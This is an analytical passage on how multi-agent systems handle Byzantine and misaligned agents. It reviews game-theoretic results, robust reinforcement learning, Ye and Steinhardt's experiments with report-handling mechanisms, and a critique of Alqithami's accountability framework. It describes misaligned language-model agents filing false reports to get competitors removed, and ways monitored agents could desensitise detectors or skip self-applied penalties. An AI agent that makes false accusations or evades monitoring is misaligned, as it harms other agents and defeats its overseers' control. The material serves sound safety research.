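The analysis uses a game in which each computer on a grid decides whether to install antivirus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers connected to it, each of which loses L. Byzantine computers falsely claim to be protected.

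Suppose 1,000 computers are arranged in ten columns of 100, with L = 10 and software on every second column. An unprotected computer catches the virus with probability 100/1,000, so it expects to lose 1, which equals the price of the software, and it has no reason to switch. The total cost is 1,000. If one Byzantine computer in each of the first two protected columns falsely claims to have the software, three unprotected columns become a single cluster of 302 computers. Each of the 300 selfish computers in the cluster expects to lose 3.02, for a total of 906. Adding 200 for the remaining unprotected computers and 498 for the software brings the total cost to 1,604, an increase of 60%.

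In this game, the damage grows faster than the number of Byzantine players, because a larger cluster is both more likely to catch the virus and more costly when it does. With s selfish players who do not suspect anything, Moscibroda and colleagues show that the price of malice is of the order of

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)

until b reaches about L/2, after which it is of the order of L.

Selfish players who know how many Byzantine players there are, but not where they are, may become more willing to do their share if they prepare for the worst case. Total cost can even fall below its level without Byzantine players. This effect is called the fear factor, and it depends on caution being useful to others. In an environment like NormGym, where cautious agents stopped working, more fear would probably lower welfare.

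Since taxes and payments fail against Byzantine players, Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that often the only solution is to exclude such players or limit their number. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) extends the price of malice to congestion games, in which players share routes or other resources, and makes each player malicious with a given probability. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) lets a designer choose the network. In that model, a suitable design can remove all the inefficiency of leaving defence to individual players, even when some nodes are Byzantine.

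### Rules that withstand a few unpredictable players

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) observe in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that any large system will have some users who do not respond to incentives as the designer expects. These users need not be hostile. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, as self-interest would predict, but the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

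The paper defines a set of strategies as t-immune if up to t players can do anything at all without making any other player worse off. The set is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating together. A (k, t)-robust set combines both properties, so a coalition of up to k players still has nothing to gain from deviating, whatever up to t other players do.

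Full contribution in the worked game is not even 1-immune, because a single free-rider lowers each other player's payoff by 8 tokens, from 32 to 24. Punishing the free-rider lowers it further, to 22. Exclusion restores it to 32 from the next round on.

Abraham and colleagues apply the idea to secret sharing, in which each of n agents holds a piece of a secret and any m correct pieces reveal it. Without cryptography, their method requires roughly

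k + t < m ≤ n - 2(k + t).

The first inequality stops the coalition and the Byzantine agents from pooling their pieces to learn the secret early. The second leaves the remaining agents with enough correct pieces to detect and repair the false ones. A suitable m exists only if n is more than three times k + t. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three such agents, for example one Byzantine agent and a coalition of two. Cryptography relaxes this limit. A false piece doesn't harm the honest agents, so they don't need to fine anyone for it, and the sender's indifference to fines doesn't matter.

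### Learning to work with agents that may be compromised

Researchers on cooperative reinforcement learning mostly try to withstand Byzantine agents rather than deter them. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an adversary may take over one agent at the start of an episode. The others don't know which one, so each agent forms a belief from its observations and updates it during the episode. An agent with an accurate belief can keep cooperating with its allies and guard only against the adversary, whereas one that treated every other agent as an adversary would lose most of the benefit of teamwork.

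The experiments used a small matrix game, a foraging game and a combat task from the video game StarCraft II. In one combat example, where agents were trained with a standard method, the compromised agent left the fight and drew two allies after it, so the last ally faced three opponents. Agents trained with beliefs kept concentrating their fire and protecting weaker allies. Averaged over several kinds of attack, they earned 5.8%, 5.9% and 25.5% more than the comparison methods in the three environments, and they did about as well as a standard method when nobody attacked. The approach uses no fines, so no wasted penalties offset these gains. But the experiments allowed only one adversary per episode, and the agents learned to recognise it from training data that labelled the adversary.

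Agents that withstand one kind of disturbance may fail under another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. Tuning agents to cooperate better also made them more robust to mild disturbances, but the link weakened as disturbances grew. Agents that coped with small random errors in everyone's actions could still fail when a single agent received false observations.

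The type of attack also determines which defence can work. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) presents a method for agents that learn by exchanging estimates over a network. The agents still converge to the best possible estimates when an adversary corrupts some of the communication links, a restricted form of Byzantine attack. Sun and Wang's *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies agents that corrupt their actions instead. A hidden group sees the team's plan, then secretly replaces its own part of it. Filtering messages can't help, because the replaced action has already changed the environment.

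Sun and Wang judge a team's policy by the return it guarantees against the worst possible attack. Their learning method never identifies the compromised agents, but if the attackers always use the worst possible attack, the policy's average shortfall from the best guarantee still shrinks towards zero with more episodes. If the attackers hold back, the data may not show how much damage they could do. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical records, but a policy that is safe in one can be badly exposed in the other. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent would stay harmless, which is also a problem for an authority that uses such records to set penalties or access.

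### Agents that misuse the reporting system

Peer reports are an easy way to gather evidence, but they also let a hostile agent harm others through false accusations. Unlike honest detection errors, which occur whether or not anyone benefits from them, false accusations can be aimed at a chosen target. An agent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to file false reports if it loses nothing by filing them and they remove a competitor.

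Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulations of 15 rounds each. In the first, marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a lake whose stock could recover, but overfishing could ruin everyone. The prompts stated the norms, and any agent could report another. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

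Half the agents in each population were misaligned. The researchers produced some by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They produced others with three prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse reports.

At first, every report led to immediate removal. The agents trained on bad data broke the norms more often than well-trained agents, and in the social media and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports without being trained to. Compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing simulation, the same misaligned agents mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. An agent that wants votes gains from removing any competitor, while one that wants fish gains most from removing those that overfish. These agents were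 not Byzantine in the strict sense, because they seem to have responded to what they could gain. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less discriminating, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

A second model family behaved the same way, so the problem was not specific to one model. More training on bad data increased the number of false reports. Having 64 competitors instead of 16 made no clear difference.

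### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every reported agent.
- **Checked** asks a small language model to examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation as a reporter, and checks the accused only when the reputations of its accusers add up to a threshold.
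- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report by the same agent costs more reputation than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has the reputation (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). It starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so one report from a newcomer is enough to start a check. The weakness is that an agent can offset each false report with two accurate ones and keep its standing indefinitely. EscRepVote makes the first false report count as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which gives

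reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

| False reports | Reputation in RepVote | Reputation in EscRepVote | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3, RepVote | Accurate reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

The reputation columns assume that the agent has filed no accurate reports. Under EscRepVote, it would take four agents with two false reports each to start a check. The mechanism works even on an accuser that ignores penalties, because it takes away the accuser's influence instead of its payoff.

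The escalation also has a drawback that 15 rounds are too few to reveal. The formula treats an honest mistake, or an error by the checking model, like a deliberate lie. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls below its starting level after about 107 reports, and after 1,000 it is 0.20. A long-lived system that used the formula would probably have to let old errors expire.

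### How well the mechanisms separated violators from others

To score a mechanism, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that it had removed after each round. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve (AUC) by the area that random removal would produce over the same range. The result is the normalized AUC, and a score of 1 is no better than chance. If a population has equal numbers of violators and compliant agents, a mechanism that steadily removes three violators for every compliant agent scores 3. The score does not depend on how many agents the mechanism removes, so removing 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents counts the same as removing 60% and 20%.

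Three simulations and four kinds of misaligned agent make 12 settings, with eight runs in each:

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score | Settings in which it ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 1.08 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 1.89 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 1.93 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 2.41 | 4.47 | 11 |

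Backfire and EscRepVote had similar median scores, but Backfire was much less predictable. It ranked first in five of the six settings whose prompts hinted at misusing reports or openly demanded it, because agents that filed many false reports soon removed themselves. Its worst result, 0.72, came from the chatbot simulation with agents trained on bad data and was the worst in the comparison. Under Backfire, one honest mistake or one error by the checking model can remove a compliant agent. In one social media setting, Backfire removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end but roughly twice as many compliant agents. It may also discourage honest reporting, since the reporter bears the whole risk while all the remaining agents benefit from an accurate report.

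EscRepVote never removes an agent for making a report, so it avoids these losses. It also used less computing for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, although in one setting it used 71% more. A designer who doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect has good reason to prefer it. But small differences in the scores mean little. When the researchers repeated some settings with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote's score changed from 2.76 to 3.40 in one and from 3.93 to 3.13 in another.

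None of these scores measures total welfare. In the social media simulation, removing a compliant agent mainly shifts its votes to competitors, but users may see more deceptive posts. In the fishery, removing one agent could raise the total catch by letting the stock recover, or lower it by leaving fish uncaught. A mechanism with a high score could therefore leave the group worse off than a lenient one would.

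The misaligned share of 50% is also far above the 5–10% in some other simulations. If a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, 25% of those removed are innocent when half the population violates, and 86% are innocent when 5% does. The innocent share rises for the same reason as with fines. Fewer misaligned agents would also file fewer false reports, so the actual figure would probably be below 86%, but Ye and Steinhardt did not vary the misaligned share.

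## A simulation that varied penalty, redistribution, observability and Byzantine share

The resource task used earlier to compare fines with a hard clamp comes from tests of Alqithami's Adaptive Accountability Framework. This system monitors a network of agents, estimates which agents caused each violation, penalises them and restricts those that continue. The tests varied the fine, the rule for dividing the resource, what agents could see and the share of Byzantine agents, so they cover most of the factors discussed so far.

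The work has appeared in three versions, and its claims have become much more modest. The conference version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), reported that the framework prevented collusion or hoarding in over 90% of tested configurations. The first extended version compared the framework with plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the framework, average violations fell from 0.48 to 0.07 and welfare rose by 12–18%.

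The revised version, from March 2026, covers 324 combinations of settings. The framework had fewer executed violations than plain PPO in 96% of them, but the median reduction was only 11.9% and the median change in welfare was 0.4%.

### From a record of events to a restriction

At every step, each agent produces a 40-byte record containing the time, its identity, its reward and coded summaries of what it observed and did. Servers store these records in a ledger that reveals later tampering. A statistical test then links an earlier event to a later one if the first helps to predict the second. If two agents respond to the same shortage and one responds slightly sooner, the test may wrongly identify the first agent's request as a cause of the second's.

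The framework follows these links back from a violation to assign responsibility. A chain of n links has a weight of 0.8ⁿ, and an agent's responsibility is its share of the total weight. If one agent is connected to a violation by one link and another by a chain of three, their weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so they receive 61% and 39% of the blame. The shares add up to 1 whenever the framework finds any chain, so if the main culprit's records are missing, the blame shifts to agents whose records arrived.

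To detect a harmful pattern, the framework tracks a statistic such as inequality in the agents' current rewards. It keeps a running sum S, which it updates at each step:

S ← max(0, S + Z - μ - δ).

Here Z is the current value, μ is the normal value and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. When S exceeds a threshold, the framework raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Suppose inequality is normally 0.10, the allowance is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.30. If inequality jumps to 0.20 and stays there, S grows by 0.08 per step and triggers an alarm on the fourth step. If it jumps for only one step, S soon returns to zero.

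The threshold rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each step without one, which pushes the frequency of alarms towards a target such as 5%. The adjustment is the same for true and false alarms, so a group that keeps violating the norm can make the detector less sensitive.

After an alarm, the framework has three main responses:

- **Penalties:** the agents with the highest responsibility lose reward at each of the next 25 steps, in proportion to their responsibility.
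- **Policy patching:** an agent that receives two penalties within 100 seconds has to load a small program that blocks forbidden actions. This is a hard restriction.
- **Weaker communication:** if the framework suspects collusion, it reduces the strength of the links between the suspects.

If three separate alarms occur within 300 seconds, the framework also freezes the agents' learning and alerts a human operator.

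In one run with 50 agents, four formed a cartel that requested more than 80% of the resource at every step. The framework raised an alarm at step 137 and began penalising them at step 146, which lowered their average gain from 10.4 to 3.1 per step. It then weakened their communication, and the cartel broke up by about step 190. Because the framework used several measures in the same run, the result does not show which were necessary.

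### A welfare gain made of unpaid fines

Alqithami describes case studies of resource sharing and collaborative work. The rules of the resource-sharing task are simple enough that a reader can check its welfare figures by hand. At each step, agents request units from a pool of 100, and if their requests total more than 100, the system divides the whole pool among them. Each agent's reward is its own allocation plus 0.3 times the average allocation, minus a fine if its request was too large.

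With N agents and a fully used pool, the average allocation is 100/N. The average reward before fines is therefore 1.3 times that, or 130/N. If v is the violation rate and f is the fine, welfare per agent is

W = 130/N - fv.

The main results use a fine of 0.2. In the table, "no intervention" means the detector runs but its alarms have no effect, so the agents behave as they do under plain PPO.

| Agents | Enforcement | Violation rate | Welfare from the formula | Reported welfare |
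|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No intervention | 0.520 | 12.896 | 12.896 |
| 10 | Full framework | 0.411 | 12.918 | 12.918 |
| 50 | No intervention | 0.754 | 2.449 | 2.449 |
| 50 | Full framework | 0.626 | 2.475 | 2.475 |
| 100 | No intervention | 0.706 | 1.159 | 1.159 |
| 100 | Full framework | 0.634 | 1.173 | 1.173 |

The formula matches every reported figure. The agents produce the same output with or without the framework, and welfare is higher with it only because they pay fewer fines. For 10 agents, welfare under the hard clamp is 13.000, which is 130/10 with no fines. If the fines were transfers, the welfare gains from both the clamp and the framework would vanish.

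Abolishing the fine would also raise welfare to 13.000, even if every agent made excessive requests. A violation does no harm in this task (h = 0 in the fine model), so the welfare figures can't show whether this norm is worth enforcing.

The framework did not consistently make the distribution more equal, a benefit that might still have made a norm against hoarding worthwhile. With 10 agents, it reduced the Gini index of inequality only slightly, from 0.206 to 0.203. The index rose with 50 agents and with 100 (from 0.159 to 0.167 with 100). Agents that the framework has restricted may lose resources to unrestricted ones.

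The percentage gain in welfare grows from 0.2% with 10 agents to 1.2% with 100, mainly because each agent's share of the pool shrinks from 10 units to 1 while the fine stays at 0.2. Even perfect compliance could raise welfare by only 0.8% with 10 agents, 6.2% with 50 and 12.2% with 100. If the same rules applied to the first extended version, a gain of 12–18% would have been impossible in the smaller groups at this fine.

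The welfare figures also exclude the overhead of storing records, testing for links and running the detector. Alqithami estimates that the ledger for 100 agents needs 492 MB for a million steps, but the stated formula of (100 + 8 × 8) × 40 bytes per step gives about 6.6 GB. That would still fit in the 16 GB of memory on the intended machines, but even a small overhead could cancel a welfare gain of 0.02 per agent and step.

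These calculations apply to resource sharing with a fine of 0.2. In a task where violations reduce output, fewer violations could raise welfare by preventing that loss.

### Restriction does the work

Alqithami also ran the framework with some of its parts switched off, a procedure called ablation. The violation rates were as follows:

| Agents | Detection only | Penalties only | Restriction only | Full framework |
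|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

Penalties alone had no visible effect on violations. Restriction alone achieved nearly all of the full framework's reduction, and the small differences between the two are within the reported uncertainty. When Alqithami removed the step that assigns responsibility, violations returned to the level without intervention, presumably because the framework could no longer identify which agents to restrict.

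These results contradict the claim, made in the first extended version, that local penalties are sufficient to limit violations and welfare losses.

The deterrence condition may explain why the ordinary fine failed. In the first extended version, a request for at least 60 of the 100 units is a violation, and the system can divide the pool in proportion to requests. Suppose that 10 agents each request just under 60 units and receive 10. An agent that requests 100 instead receives about 15.6, so it gains 5.6 units for a fine of 0.2. With 100 agents, it gains only about 0.66, but this is still more than the largest fine tested in that version, 0.35.

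The framework's additional penalties should have closed this gap, but they had no visible effect on the welfare figures either. With penalties only, welfare for 10 agents was 12.896, exactly the value expected from the ordinary fine alone. The additional penalties may have been very small or rare, the welfare measure may have excluded them, or the agents may have had too little opportunity to learn from them. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that a larger or better-timed penalty would fail.

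In this task, the hard clamp achieves a lower violation rate and higher welfare than the full framework. The clamp applies to everyone from the start, while the framework restricts only agents already blamed twice. Selective restriction would have an advantage if some agents had good reasons to exceed the limit, as an emergency vehicle might, but no agent in this task does.

### The theorem behind the penalties

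Alqithami supports the use of penalties with a "bounded-compromise theorem". According to the theorem, the long-run share of violations is at most

η* = αH / (λH - g_max),

where α is the false-alarm rate, H is the number of steps that a penalty lasts, λ is the penalty per step and g_max limits how much an adversary can gain. The only condition on the penalty is that λH exceeds g_max.

Suppose α is 0.05, H is 25 and g_max is 5. A penalty λ of 0.7 per step then gives a bound of 1.25/12.5, or 10%. A penalty of 0.21 also meets the condition, because 25 × 0.21 = 5.25, but the bound is then 1.25/0.25, or 500%, and a bound above 100% rules out nothing. To get a bound below 100%, λ has to exceed α + g_max/H, which is 0.25 here.

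Alqithami also gives a formula for the smallest penalty that achieves a chosen bound, but it contains an algebraic error:

| | Formula for λ | Penalty for a 10% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | α/η* + g_max/H | 0.7 |
| Published formula | (g_max + αH)/(Hη*) | 2.5 |

The published formula divides the adversary's gain by η* as well, so the penalty it gives is more than three times too large. The excess doesn't harm compliance, but it needlessly reduces total welfare if penalties destroy payoff and sometimes hit innocent agents.

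A more serious problem than this algebra is that the theorem's assumptions define g_max as the adversary's gain *per step*, but the formula subtracts it only once from a penalty that lasts H steps. An adversary that gains 5 per step gains 125 over 25 steps, while a penalty of 0.7 per step takes away only 17.5. The penalty would have to be above 5 per step to make violations unprofitable. The proof first puts the adversary's maximum gain over the penalty period at g_max × H, but then subtracts only g_max.

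The bound also changes with the unit of payoff. If a designer records the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ and g_max become 100 times larger and the bound becomes 100 times smaller. But the agents face the same choices, so their violation rate cannot change.

The formula also doesn't account for missed violations. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a false-alarm rate of zero, so the theorem would imply zero violations even though nobody was ever penalised. Finally, the proof assumes that violations between penalty periods average about η* + α, which is close to the theorem's conclusion.

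None of this undermines the ordinary deterrence condition, but the theorem does not give a reliable limit on violations, so designers should not use it to set penalties.

### Byzantine agents and larger groups

The proof also relies on adversaries responding to payoff, which Byzantine agents need not do.

Alqithami's first extended version added 90 runs in which 5% of agents were Byzantine and always requested the maximum amount. It reports a violation rate of 0.06 with only ordinary learners and 0.19 with the Byzantine agents included. If these rates are shares of all actions, the Byzantine agents account for at most 0.05 of the 0.19, so the other agents must have violated the norm in about 15% of their actions, up from 6%. Greedy requests may have left ordinary agents with less and given them more reason to be greedy too, or the Byzantine agents may have taken up most of the supervisor's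 attention.

Alqithami takes both rates to match the theoretical bound. But the formula does not include the number of Byzantine agents, so it gives both populations the same bound unless another quantity changes. The rates are also doubtful, since the revised version reports violation rates of 0.41 to 0.63 for the full framework even without Byzantine agents.

The 324 regimes in the revised version also vary the Byzantine share. The framework had fewer violations than plain PPO in nearly all of them, so it probably helped in most of the regimes with Byzantine agents. This fits the ablation, because blocking stops a request whether or not the agent cares about payoff.

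Real attackers could be harder to control than agents that always ask for too much. The threat model allows adversaries to falsify messages or create conflicting versions of the ledger, which could shift the blame to innocent agents. The published design also relies on each agent to carry out its own punishment by checking the supervisor's digital signature, subtracting the penalty from its reward and loading the program that blocks forbidden actions. A hostile agent that controls its own software could skip all three steps. The system that hands out the resource would have to enforce the limit to restrict such an agent reliably.

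The framework also becomes less effective as groups grow. It reduced violations by 21% with 10 agents, 17% with 50 and 10% with 100, and the effect shrank further in tests with 200 and 500 agents. The supervisor acts only on the agents with the highest responsibility scores. If it handles the same number after each alarm, it reaches a smaller share of a larger group, a problem that a clamp on every agent avoids.

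### Redistribution and extra information

The revised version varies redistribution and observability but does not report results separately for either, and it does not define the redistribution parameter. The first extended version does give a formula. When requests exceed the pool, an agent that requests q units receives a share proportional to qˢ, where s is the parameter. (The paper calls it α, which also stands for the false-alarm rate.) For two agents that request 80 and 40 units from a pool of 100, the formula gives:

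| Parameter s | Agent requesting 80 | Agent requesting 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.25 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

The accompanying text reverses these cases, describing 1 as the fair share and values near 0 as strict proportionality. It also equates "no redistribution" with s = 1 in one place and s = 0 in another. The distinction matters for enforcement because at s = 0 an agent gains nothing from a larger request once the pool is oversubscribed, so even a fine of 0.05 should deter hoarding. By contrast, the payback rules discussed earlier redistribute the fine but don't remove the temptation to hoard.

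The observability setting also has a confusing name. When "partial observability" is off, agents see only their local surroundings. Turning it on gives them *more* information by adding a noisy signal about the whole system.

Alqithami's conference paper reports average reward and inequality for 16 combinations of these settings, all with the framework running. Each row below averages the four combinations that share the setting:

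| Setting | Reward, 10 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Reward, 50 agents | Gini, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 0.05 | 189.6 | 0.032 | 95.7 | 0.055 |
| Fine of 0.20 | 112.0 | 0.077 | 127.2 | 0.057 |
| No redistribution | 191.4 | 0.020 | 82.0 | 0.092 |
| Redistribution | 110.2 | 0.089 | 140.8 | 0.021 |
| No extra signal | 144.2 | 0.073 | 76.2 | 0.088 |
| Noisy signal | 157.4 | 0.036 | 146.7 | 0.024 |

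The noisy signal was the factor most consistently associated with better results. Inequality was lower with it in seven of the eight matched comparisons, and reward was higher in six. The signal may help agents avoid useless requests by indicating that the resource is scarce, though the paper does not test this.

The larger fine was associated with a lower average reward among 10 agents and a higher one among 50. Redistribution was associated with higher rewards and less inequality among 50 agents, but with lower rewards and more inequality among 10. Alqithami's conclusion that redistribution often reduces inequality while keeping rewards relatively high therefore describes only the larger group. This reversal is hard to explain because it is unclear what the parameter means, and the table doesn't include any measure of how much results varied between runs.

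The table also contains no violation rates and no comparison with plain PPO, so it cannot show whether any of these settings increased compliance but reduced welfare. A low Gini index can accompany either high or low welfare. With 50 agents, a fine of 0.20 and the noisy signal, rewards were almost equal across agents both with redistribution (Gini index 0.011) and without it (0.037), but the average reward was 239.59 with redistribution and 4.28 without it.
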